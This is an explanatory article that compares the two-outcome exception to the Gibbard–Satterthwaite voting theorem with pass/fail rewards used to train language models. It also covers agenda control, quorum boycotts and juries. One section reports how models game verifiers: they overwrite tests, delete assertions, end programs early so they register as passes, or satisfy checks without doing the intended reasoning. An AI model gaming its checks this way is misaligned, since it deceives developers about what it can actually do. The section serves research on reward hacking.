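# Do two outcomes prevent gaming? Majority voting and pass/fail rewards for AI

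## Background: the voting theorem and the pass/fail reward

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. It concerns strategic voting, in which a voter submits a false ranking of the candidates to get a better result than the true ranking would bring. When three or more candidates can win, every voting rule except dictatorship is sometimes vulnerable to strategic voting. This is no longer true when only two can win, because majority rule then gives no voter a reason to lie.

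Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding some of what they do, also has a two-outcome case. Developers now train many language models with rewards that have only two values, pass and fail, mostly on mathematics and programming tasks. Several groups of researchers have described these rewards as hard to game, and some have called them "unhackable".

### The theorem and its exception

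The theorem covers voting rules that take one ranking of the candidates from each voter and choose a single winner without using chance. Voters may rank the candidates in any order. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other ballots are. It is dictatorial if the same voter always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win. The theorem is that any strategy-proof rule under which at least three candidates can win is dictatorial.

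Nine voters are choosing among Adams, Brown and Clark. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Four voters put Adams first and four put Brown first. The ninth prefers Clark, then Brown, then Adams. If the ninth voter votes honestly, Adams and Brown tie at four and Adams wins the tie-break. If the ninth voter falsely ranks Brown first, Brown wins five to four, and the voter gets their second choice instead of their last. By the theorem, no other counting rule can prevent every situation like this unless it makes one voter a dictator. The theorem doesn't address how often such situations arise or how much a voter must know about the other ballots to spot one.

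The result depends on voters being free to rank the candidates in any order. Suppose instead that the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Electing the median voter's favourite is then strategy-proof, and no voter is a dictator, however many candidates there are.

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that strategic voting is unavoidable. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), deriving it from a broader theorem about game forms, which are procedures that turn players' moves into an outcome without assuming anything about what the players want. The theorem is that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player, whatever their wishes, a move that is best against anything the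 others do. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the voting result independently, by a different route, and published it in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1975. Eichinger (2009) goes through that proof in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, a presentation with the same title as Satterthwaite's paper.

The theorem's statement includes the exception for two outcomes. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) states the joint result that a rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots without chance is manipulable, dictatorial, or "restricted to no more than two possible outcomes". The number of possible outcomes is the number of candidates who can win, which may differ from the number of names on the ballot. The exception therefore covers a rule that lists ten names but can elect only two of them, but not a contest between two people in which "none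 of the above" can also win. With two possible outcomes, majority rule is strategy-proof, because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

The same 1977 paper extended the analysis to rules that use chance. If voters rank the candidates without ties, every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ranking alone or, again, chooses between two candidates fixed in advance. One of Gibbard's examples is to draw two candidates' names from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. This method is strategy-proof, but Gibbard thought it an unattractive way to make a decision.

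### How pass/fail training works

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes in ways that bring higher rewards. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible response to a prompt. Expected reward is the average reward a policy would earn over very many attempts, calculated by multiplying the reward of each possible response by its probability and adding up the results. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected reward over the long term.

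In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, people judge a sample of responses and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model's score serves as a graded reward, with many possible values. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. In coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term RLVR to the training method for a model called Tülu 3. They report that RLVR is now the basis for most open reasoning models, which are free to download and write out their working before they answer.

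The verifier is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt passes. It gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the expected reward is the probability that the verifier accepts what the model writes, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains.

A common method for using the marks to update the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, the answer key lists 408, and the model makes eight attempts.

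| Attempt | Working | Final answer | Reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sound | 408 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | 350 + 58, two slips that cancel | 408 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Sound | "four hundred and eight" | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 to 8 | Wrong | Various wrong numbers | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the eight pass, so the group's average reward is 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.48. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the scores in the last column. The training step makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. Another term in the calculation penalizes large departures from a reference version of the model.

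The reward has two values, but how strongly it affects training depends on how many attempts in the group pass. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its score would have been +2.65. If seven had passed, each of those seven would have scored +0.38. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did much to popularise this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 32 questions at each step and 16 attempts at each question. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

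### When the mark is wrong

An attempt is a true success if it does what the designer wanted, whether or not the verifier passes it. A false positive is an attempt that passes but is not a true success, and a false negative is a true success that the verifier rejects. Attempt 4 in the table is a false negative because its working is sound and its answer is right, but a program that searches for the characters "408" does not find them. Gupta and Joshi give the everyday example of a checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

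Attempt 3 is harder to classify. It is a true success if the designer only wanted the right number, but a false positive if the designer wanted a model that can multiply. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about correct answers that rest on flawed steps. This means no one can count a verifier's errors before deciding what it was supposed to detect.

If the designer wanted sound working, then one of the five attempts that deserved to fail has passed (a false positive rate of 20%), and one of the three that deserved to pass has failed (a false negative rate of 33%). The pass rate alone would reveal neither mistake, because three attempts passed and three deserved to. GRPO reinforces the cancelling slips just as strongly as the sound working in attempts 1 and 2.

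Reward hacking is a change in the policy, so one lucky pass does not qualify. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. Many researchers also use the term when a model bypasses the task and collects the reward some other way, and Joar Skalse and colleagues have formalized it using pairs of reward functions. "Gaming" is a looser, everyday word for the same thing. Neither term need imply an intention to cheat, since training that reinforces whatever passes will also reinforce false positives if the model produces them often enough.

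Hacking is also hard to measure because the true reward for an individual attempt is usually unavailable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that earlier studies therefore inferred hacking from later evaluations, held-out tests or anecdotes.

### Is a pass/fail check hard to game?

The argument for pass/fail checks began with objections to learned reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation." *DeepSeek-R1* later explained that DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were "susceptible to reward hacking" during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general conversation, where no answer key exists, but it limited the preference-based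 rewards to the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure might lead to hacking.

Srivastava and Aggarwal's explanation treats a learned reward model's score as the true quality of a response plus some error. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by finding responses with a large, favourable error, and a sufficiently capable policy will eventually find such responses. A compiler or a formal proof checker does not estimate quality in this way. Srivastava and Aggarwal conclude that because a model cannot trick such a program, RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking".

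In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) mention in passing that recent research adopts exact match with a known answer as "unhackable rewards", and they built their own verifier in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi cite this paper, the DeepSeek-R1 paper and the survey for their remark that researchers have widely assumed RLVR to be difficult to game.

All three rely on a fixed rule with a known right answer, not on the number of values the reward can take. DeepSeek added a reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer, so the total could take more than two values. Cui and colleagues gave 1 or 0 in mathematics but a graded reward in coding, equal to the share of tests passed, and they introduced both with the same remark about unhackable rewards. The fixed rule and the two values are therefore separate possible sources of protection,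 and most RLVR systems in mathematics have both. If the voting theorem bears on rewards at all, it could only bear on the use of two values.

Other researchers doubt that the gaming ever went away and think models now exploit the check instead. Gupta and Joshi object that a verifier is a program, and sometimes another model, with its own failures, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* argues that if expected reward is the probability of acceptance, a policy that passes 90% of the time by solving problems earns the same as one that passes 90% of the time by exploiting a flaw in the check.

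*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes how models can game the check that decides whether they pass. Coding models have overwritten the tests meant to judge them, deleted assertions (the lines in a test that state what must be true), or ended a program early so that it registered as a pass. The paper itself studies a subtler case, in which models leave the check alone and write answers that satisfy it without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

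The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Srivastava and Aggarwal rule out reward hacking, but in the same section they warn that a policy will "aggressively exploit coverage gaps" if a set of tests is not exhaustive. *VeriGate* (2026) calls such rewards difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy". Both camps seem to accept that a perfect check would be safe from false positives and that a bad one would not. Majority rule between two candidates removes the reason to lie without anybody having to inspect a voter's true preferences, whereas a pass/fail reward cannot exist without a check. It is therefore unsettled whether limiting a reward to two values protects anything by itself or whether all the protection comes from the check.

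## Why nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options

Suppose an odd number of voters choose between A and B by majority. One of them, Dana, prefers A, and everyone else's ballots are fixed. If one option leads by two or more votes among the others, Dana cannot change the result, so a false vote gains nothing. If the others split evenly, Dana is a pivotal voter, whose vote decides the winner, so a false vote for B makes B win. Lying never gets Dana a better result than voting honestly, so majority rule between two options is strategy-proof.

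An even number of voters makes ties possible, but the argument still holds if the tie-break rule is fixed. If ties go to A, Dana's vote decides the outcome when B leads by one among the other voters. An honest vote for A creates a tie, which A wins, while a false vote for B lets B win.

Dana doesn't need to know anything about the other voters, who may be honest, confused or lying. But the proof assumes that the two options and the set of voters are fixed, and that Dana cares only about which option wins. These assumptions can fail in votes involving agendas, quorums or juries.

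### Added support must never hurt

The proof must also rule out the possibility that Dana's vote for A makes B win. This cannot happen under majority rule, but it can under other rules. Suppose three people vote under a rule that the option with an odd number of votes wins. If two vote for A and one votes for B, B wins. If either of A's supporters switches to B, A is left with one vote and wins.

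This odd-number rule comes from *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010). In the paper's example, three voters have statistically linked preferences. The rule gives them a higher average benefit than majority rule does, and honesty is each voter's best choice on average. But a voter who found out how the other two were voting could still gain by lying. Strategy-proofness is stricter because it requires honesty to be each voter's best choice whatever ballots the others cast.

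When every voter strictly prefers one option to the other, this backfiring is the only thing that can go wrong. Call a rule monotone if extra support for an option never turns its win into a loss. A rule between two options is strategy-proof exactly when it is monotone, and both halves of the proof are short:

- Suppose the rule is not monotone. Then in some situation A wins without Dana's vote and loses with it. If Dana prefers A, voting for B gets Dana a better result than honesty.
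- Suppose the rule is monotone and Dana prefers A. If A wins when Dana falsely votes for B, then A also wins when Dana honestly votes for A, because honesty only adds support. So a lie can never win Dana anything that the truth would have lost.

In *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) proved a more general version that also covers indifferent voters and rankings that include other options.

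Many familiar rules are monotone. A quota rule adopts A if at least a fixed number of voters support it, such as two-thirds of a parliament. A weighted vote, such as one at a shareholders' meeting, adopts A if the total weight of its supporters reaches a threshold. More generally, a committee in the technical sense is a list of the groups of voters whose combined support is enough for A to win, where adding members to a winning group always leaves it winning. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, showed that for strict preferences between two options, every strategy-proof rule under which either option can win is a form of voting by committee. Basile, Rao and Rao (2022), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, extended this to electorates of any size, including infinite ones.

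Some committees are not weighted votes. Suppose A wins if voters 1 and 2 both support it, or if voters 3 and 4 both do, but no other pair is enough. In a weighted vote, each winning pair would have to reach the threshold, so the four weights would add up to at least twice the threshold. But voters 1 and 3 together must fall below the threshold, and so must voters 2 and 4, which means the four weights would add up to less than twice the threshold. No weights can meet both conditions, yet the rule is monotone and nobody can gain by lying.

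### Eighteen rules for three voters

Three voters choosing between two options can cast eight possible sets of ballots, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible voting rules, each assigning a winner to every set. Twenty of these rules are monotone. Two of those always choose the same option regardless of the votes, which leaves 18 strategy-proof rules under which the votes matter.

| A wins if it has the support of | Number of rules | Example: weights of voters 1, 2 and 3, and threshold |
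|---|---|---|
| One particular voter (a dictator) | 3 | 1, 0, 0; threshold 1 |
| At least one of two particular voters | 3 | 1, 1, 0; threshold 1 |
| Both of two particular voters | 3 | 1, 1, 0; threshold 2 |
| One particular voter, or both of the others | 3 | 2, 1, 1; threshold 2 |
| One particular voter and at least one other | 3 | 2, 1, 1; threshold 3 |
| Anyone | 1 | 1, 1, 1; threshold 1 |
| Any two voters | 1 | 1, 1, 1; threshold 2 |
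| All three voters | 1 | 1, 1, 1; threshold 3 |

Three of the 18 rules are dictatorships, so a vote between two options still allows dictators, but it also allows 15 other rules. With three options, three voters can submit 216 different combinations of rankings, and there are about 10¹⁰³ ways of assigning a winner to every combination. Among the rules that let each of the three options win, only the three dictatorships are strategy-proof. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020) state both cases in one theorem in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*. Strategy-proof rules are committees when there are two possible winners and, in a finite electorate, dictatorships when there are three or more.

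Strategy-proofness alone therefore gives no reason to choose majority rule over unanimity or a dictator, but fairness conditions do. If the rule must treat all voters alike, only the last three rows of the table qualify. These are quota rules. *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2020) restates the general result that *n* voters with strict preferences have exactly *n* + 2 strategy-proof rules of this kind, including the two constant ones. If the rule must instead treat the two options alike, so that swapping A and B on every ballot swaps the winner, only the three dictatorships and majority rule qualify, so majority rule is the only one that meets both conditions.

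Kenneth May had already singled out majority rule in a similar way two decades before Gibbard's proof, without mentioning strategic voting. In the notation of *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009), each voter reports 1 for one option, −1 for the other or 0 for indifference, and the group's verdict is 1, −1 or 0 for a tie. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) proves that simple majority is the only rule that always gives a verdict, treats voters alike, treats options alike and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if the group is tied or already favours an option, and one voter moves towards that option, the group must then favour it.

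If all voters count equally, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the rule also treats both options equally, equal numbers must give a tie. One extra supporter must then break the tie in that side's favor, and further supporters cannot undo the win, so the larger side always wins.

In *May's Theorem*, Weisstein shortens this to the statement that simple majority is the only procedure that is "anonymous, dual, and monotonic". Once ties are allowed, "monotonic" must mean positively responsive. Otherwise, a rule that declares every vote a tie would also qualify, since it treats all voters and both options alike, and extra support never hurts an option because it never changes the result.

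May's theorem has to allow ties because, if four voters split two against two, no rule can treat the voters equally and the options equally and still name a winner without using chance. A fixed tie-break keeps the vote strategy-proof but favours one option.

### Options that cannot win and voters who are indifferent

Only options that can win count towards the limit of two, so the designer of a vote can deliberately restrict the possible winners, as Barberà and colleagues point out. Basile and colleagues give the example of a community planning a school. Residents may have views on dozens of combinations of location, age group and teaching format, but the organisers can limit the final choice to two plans.

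If residents rank all the plans without ties, a strategy-proof rule must ignore everything on their ballots except which of the two eligible plans they prefer. Suppose a resident who prefers plan A to plan B could change the winner from A to B by moving a third plan up or down the ranking. If their honest ranking were the one that elects B, they could get A by submitting the ranking that elects A instead.

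This argument fails for a resident who is indifferent between A and B, because they have nothing to gain either way. Basile and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, of which only *a* and *b* can win. Option *b* wins if the first voter prefers it to *a*, or is indifferent between them but likes *c* better than both. Otherwise *a* wins. The first voter's opinion of *c* therefore sometimes decides the result, even though *c* cannot win. Still, nobody can gain by lying, because the first voter gets whichever of *a* and *b* they prefer, if they have a preference, and the second voter has no influence.

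Allowing voters to be indifferent between the two options also increases the number of strategy-proof rules. Basile and colleagues show that the number of these rules that treat voters alike rises from *n* + 2 to 2ⁿ⁺¹, where *n* is the number of voters. For three voters it rises from 5 to 16, and for eleven voters from 13 to 4,096.

Gaining support must still never make an option lose, but voters can now also be indifferent. If A wins, it must also win when an indifferent voter switches to A, and when a supporter of B becomes indifferent. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020) prove in *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof* that, among rules that treat voters alike, those that meet this condition are exactly the ones where no voter can gain by lying. If A could lose because an indifferent voter switched to A, a real supporter of A in that voter's position would do better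 to claim indifference.

In one of their examples, eleven voters decide whether to replace the status quo. Change wins if at least five voters want it. It also wins with two, three or four supporters if fewer than seven voters oppose it. If three voters want change, seven oppose it and one is indifferent, the status quo stays. If one of the seven opponents pretended to be indifferent, change would win, so pretending can only hurt that voter.

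All such rules can be built as a sequence of quotas, where each later quota applies only if the earlier ones have not decided the vote. In the status-quo example, the first quota is five for change, which corresponds to seven against. If neither side reaches its number, the next quota is two for change or ten against. If neither side reaches that quota either, the status quo stays.

Rules that treat voters unequally can have a similar sequence. In a serial dictatorship, one voter decides, and if that voter is indifferent, another decides, whom Gibbard called the "prime henchman". Larsson and Svensson found that when voters can be indifferent, strategy-proof voting rules combine this kind of succession with an extended form of voting by committee.

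### Lying in groups

A voting rule can be safe from lying by individuals but not from lying by groups that coordinate their ballots. With two options, this does not happen if every member of the group must gain from the lie. Suppose B wins an honest vote and a group of voters all prefer A. They are already voting for A, so any false ballot from the group takes support away from A, and under a monotone rule losing support cannot make A win. Barberà and colleagues therefore treat individual strategy-proofness and this form of group strategy-proofness as equivalent whenever only two options can win. The equivalence can fail in infinite electorates.

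Indifferent voters are an exception, because they can lie to help a friend without making themselves worse off. Suppose one voter prefers A, one prefers B and one is indifferent, with ties going to A. If all three report honestly, A wins the tie. If the indifferent voter votes for B as a favour, B wins two to one, and B's supporter is better off while the helper is no worse off. This can happen even in a dictatorship, since a dictator who doesn't care which option wins can misreport to please someone who does.

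Barberà and colleagues showed that, with three or more voters, only veto rules withstand such favours. Under a veto rule, A wins if even one voter prefers it, B wins if somebody prefers B and nobody prefers A, and the rule may choose either if everybody is indifferent. The roles of A and B can also be reversed. Indifferent voters have no favour to offer because anyone who prefers A already gets it, and anyone who prefers B can be blocked only by a voter who prefers A and would lose by cooperating. With two voters, serial dictatorships are also safe.

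That is a serious drawback, because a single voter can then overrule everyone else. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how common indifferent helpers are. When every voter strictly prefers one option, there are no indifferent helpers, and all 18 rules in the table resist manipulation by groups as well as by individuals.

### A preference over two outcomes is only a direction

The proofs so far go through cases, but one fact lies behind all of them. Let *p* be the probability that A wins, and let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be the values a voter places on the two results. The voter's expected utility, which is the average value weighted by probability, is

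*p* · *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(B) = *u*(B) + *p* · [*u*(A) − *u*(B)].

For anyone who prefers A, the bracket is positive, so the expression rises with *p*. A voter who would give up a year's salary for A and a voter who finds A very slightly nicer both want *p* to be as high as possible, so they agree about every choice between two lotteries over A and B. Attitudes to risk make no difference either, because they matter only when a person compares a middling result with a gamble between a better and a worse one, and that takes at least three possible results. With two outcomes, a voter's choices between lotteries therefore depend only on which outcome the voter prefers. The average of a pass/fail reward has the same form.

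Schmitz and Tröger use this fact to describe every strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike, including rules that involve chance. They assume that nobody is indifferent and let voters report how strongly they feel. A rule is then strategy-proof if and only if the probability of choosing B depends only on how many voters prefer B, and never falls as that number rises. Drawing one ballot at random and following it meets this condition, because B's probability is then its share of the vote. So does choosing the side with a large enough majority and tossing a coin if neither side has one. Majority rule also meets it if a coin toss settles May's ties.

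The result of a strategy-proof vote cannot depend on how strongly voters say they prefer an option, because they would exaggerate. If reporting a stronger preference for A raised A's chances, every supporter of A would report the strongest preference allowed, however little they cared. Such a vote therefore cannot protect a minority with a great deal at stake from a majority that hardly cares.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, study a weaker requirement, that honesty be best on average given what each voter believes about the others. They show that even then, how strongly a voter reports preferring an option cannot change either option's average probability of winning. With three or more voters, however, the reported strength can still be useful in deciding which option wins for each combination of reports.

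In a simplified version of their main example, three homeowners vote on a project, and keeping things as they are is worth 0 to each of them. Two of them value the project at either 10 or −100, and the third values it at either 1 or −1, with equal chances in each case. Each owner reports a value, and the rule can't depend on who submitted which report. Among rules that only count supporters, the best is to require unanimity, which gives an average total benefit of 21/8, or about 2.6. A rule that also approves the project when the reports are 10, 10 and −1 raises the average to 5. For honesty to remain each owner's best choice on average, this rule must also approve the project for two combinations of reports that honest owners never produce, (1, 1, −100) and (−100, −100, −100).

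This rule is not strategy-proof. Suppose an owner values the project at 10 and learns that the other two will report −100 and 1. If the owner reports honestly, the project fails. If the owner reports 1, the reports are 1, 1 and −100, and the project goes ahead. Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme that uses strength of preference can be fully strategy-proof.

### What a third option changes

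The election between Adams, Brown and Clark used plurality, which counts only first places, with ties broken alphabetically. Suppose five voters use the same rule. Two rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and the last ranks them C, B, A. A and B tie with two first places each, so A wins. The last voter prefers B to A and can make B win by ranking it first.

Plurality is monotone, meaning that an extra first place never makes an option lose. With two options, that is enough to ensure that nobody gains by lying. It is not enough here because the last voter can help B without changing how they rank A and B. The honest ballot (C, B, A) and the false one (B, C, A) both rank B above A, but the false one changes the winner from A to B because it gives B the first place that the honest ballot gave to C. If only A and B could win, the same five voters would elect B by three votes to two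 with honest ballots.

A runoff between the two leading options would also solve this case, since C would drop out and B would beat A. But it would let voters gain by lying in other cases. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and three rank them C, B, A. B has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and A beats C by five to three. If one of C's supporters puts B first, C drops out instead, and B beats A by five to three. That voter again gets their second choice instead of their last.

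With three options, strength of preference also matters. A voter who prefers C to B and B to A might have to choose between a ballot that makes B certain and one that gives C and A an even chance. If C is worth 10 to the voter, B is worth 8 and A is worth 0, the first ballot is better, because the second is worth 5 on average. If B is worth only 2, the second is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the voter can't choose a ballot from the ranking alone.

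## What strategic voters can still influence when two options remain

A committee with three options can avoid a three-way ballot by voting on them two at a time. Suppose Ruth ranks the options A, B, C, Sam ranks them B, C, A, and Tess ranks them C, A, B. They vote on A against B, then on the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B by two to one and then loses by two to one to C, Ruth's last choice. If Ruth votes for B in the first round, B wins that round and then beats C, both by two to one, and she gets her second choice.

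Majority rule is strategy-proof in each round taken alone, but the chain of rounds is not, because the two names on the first ballot are not the two possible final results. If A wins the first round, C wins in the end, while a first-round win for B leads to B. Ruth prefers B to C, so her best choice is to vote for B. The whole procedure can elect any of the three options and has no dictator, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it, even though no ballot lists more than two names.

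Robin Farquharson, one of the two people who conjectured the theorem, called voting by reasoning back from the last round "sophisticated". In this example, B still wins if all three members vote that way.

### The power to set the order

Whoever decides the order of the votes can pick the winner.

| First vote | Winner then meets | Result if all vote honestly | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
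| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

The option that enters last wins if members vote honestly, but if they look ahead, the winner is the option that beats it head to head. A chair who knows which way the members vote can get any of the three results in either case.

Suppose the options are points in a space, such as combinations of a tax rate and a spending level. A theorem in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (Richard McKelvey, 1976) implies that a person who controls the agenda can almost always design one that leads to the outcome they want. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) reached a similar conclusion under weaker assumptions about what voters want, and added that the final point can be one that every voter likes less than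 some alternative.

This can happen if a fourth option, D, is added and Ruth, Sam and Tess each rank it directly below A. Ruth then ranks the options A, D, B, C; Sam ranks them B, C, A, D; and Tess ranks them C, A, D, B. The chair puts A against C, then the winner against B, then the winner of that vote against D. With honest votes, C beats A, B beats C and D beats B, each by two to one. The committee chooses D, although all three members prefer A to D.

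Sam can prevent this result by looking ahead. Sam sees that B would lose to D in the last round and so votes for C over B in the second, and C then beats D. This dishonest vote saves the committee from D, so a designer should not always want to prevent strategic voting.

The chair faces other limits too. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that majority votes in such a space are much easier to steer towards the centre of opinion than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end near the centre. McKelvey's results are about what some sequence of votes could reach, but a real chair may lack the time, information or docile members to carry it out.

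### Candidates who withdraw

Candidates in an election help decide what the options are, because they can withdraw. Suppose A, B and C are candidates and the voters have the original three rankings. If all three candidates run, B wins because the voters look ahead. If C withdraws, A beats B by two votes to one. A candidate C who shares Tess's ranking prefers A to B and therefore has a reason to withdraw. No voter can gain by lying on the two-name ballot that remains, but C has changed the winner from B to A. This example comes from a 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*.

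*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) shows that a better voting rule cannot solve the problem. A rule is candidate stable if a losing candidate can never change the winner by withdrawing when everyone else stands. With at least three potential candidates, the only candidate-stable rules that always elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first are dictatorial. The result still holds, with some modifications, if each candidate always prefers to win.

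When there are only two potential candidates, the loser cannot change who wins by withdrawing. The exception for two options therefore holds here too, but it depends on how many people could have stood. A ballot with two names may be what remains after several others strategically stayed out.

### Staying at home to defeat a measure

Many referendums are binding only if enough people take part. Suppose 100 people are eligible, the quorum is 50, and 45 people intend to vote yes and 5 no. If all of them turn up, the measure passes by 45 to 5. If one opponent stays at home instead of voting no, turnout is 49 and the measure fails.

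The referendum has only two possible results, but each voter can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and abstaining can also affect the result. A strategy-proof rule for such a vote must never let a measure fail because an opponent abstained instead of voting no. A participation quorum breaks that condition, but an approval quorum, which sets a minimum number of yes votes, does not. If the measure needed at least 40 yes votes and more yes votes than no votes, it would pass whether or not the fifth opponent voted, because abstaining doesn't reduce the number of yes votes.

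A boycott can also defeat a measure when opposition to it is much stronger. If 45 people support the measure and 40 oppose it, a boycott by 36 opponents cuts turnout from 85 to 49, one short of the required 50. If all 40 stayed at home, the supporters would need 50 votes of their own, half of the electorate. The tactic is risky for opponents who might have won an ordinary vote, because the measure passes if turnout reaches 50 without them.

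This suggests that the opponents who boycott will mainly be those who expect to lose. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, derived that prediction from a model of voters' choices and tested the effect of quorums on turnout with every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries then in the European Union. They found that participation quorums, which are meant to ensure high turnout, increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Because this was not an experiment, other differences between countries may explain part of the increase, but its direction fits the model.

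On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italy held five referendums on labour law and citizenship. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and her allies encouraged their supporters to boycott them, RTÉ (2025) reported, and Meloni visited a polling station without voting. They did not ask people to vote no, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Senate speaker Ignazio La Russa promised to "campaign until people stay home", and Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, reportedly sent members a memo encouraging abstention.

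The referendums needed a turnout of 50% plus one but reached only 30.6%, according to AP News' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and job protections fails because of low turnout* (2025). Italy News' *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote* (2025) reported that between 87% and 89% of voters said yes on three of the labour questions.

Opponents had reason to stay away. On the question about unfair dismissal, yes voters made up about 27% of the electorate and no voters about 3%. If only enough additional opponents had voted to bring turnout to 50%, the no side would have grown to about 23%, and yes would have won. Opponents would have needed to turn out in still larger numbers to outvote the yes side. Nobody can tell from the totals how many of the absent 69% were boycotting, since many people skip referendums out of indifference.

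A boycott also weakens the secrecy of the ballot, because if most opponents stay at home, anybody seen at a polling station is probably a supporter. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, point to this danger and also find that quorums can favour minorities. In their model, though, some quorum rules can work against the status quo.

Changing the type of quorum may therefore help more than changing its size. *What are the best quorum rules* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) compared several designs in a laboratory experiment with an electorate in which some people voted out of civic duty. Either the approval quorum or a rejection quorum, which sets a threshold for votes against, worked best, depending on whether the aim was legitimacy, representativeness or protecting minorities.

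### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

Dana, the voter in the proof for two options, knew which option to prefer. Jurors may all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but not know whether the defendant is guilty.

Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each of three jurors forms a private impression of the evidence, called a signal, which is right 70% of the time. The signals are independent given the truth, an assumption that also matters for panels of AI judges. All three jurors must vote guilty to convict; otherwise, the defendant is acquitted. The jurors consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad.

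One juror has an innocent signal, and the other two will vote according to their signals. This juror's vote matters only if both of the others vote guilty, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. In that case there are two guilty signals and one innocent one, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if the defendant is innocent. Guilt is therefore 70% likely in the only situation where the vote counts, so the juror should vote guilty despite the innocent signal.

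A juror who wanted to be 90% sure before convicting would still vote innocent here. But on a jury of twelve, eleven guilty signals against one innocent signal make guilt more than 99.9% likely, so even a very cautious juror would vote guilty.

This is consistent with the strategy-proofness of two-option votes, because that proof covers voters whose preference between the options stays the same whatever the others know. Jurors' preferences depend on whether the defendant is guilty, and they can infer something about guilt from the situation in which their vote matters. They can therefore vote against their signals without misreporting which verdict they prefer.

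According to the Condorcet jury theorem, an old argument for majority voting, a majority is more likely than any one person to choose the better of two options. Most proofs assumed that people vote as their own information suggests. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that even when all the voters want the same thing, this behaviour is generally not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing only their own vote.

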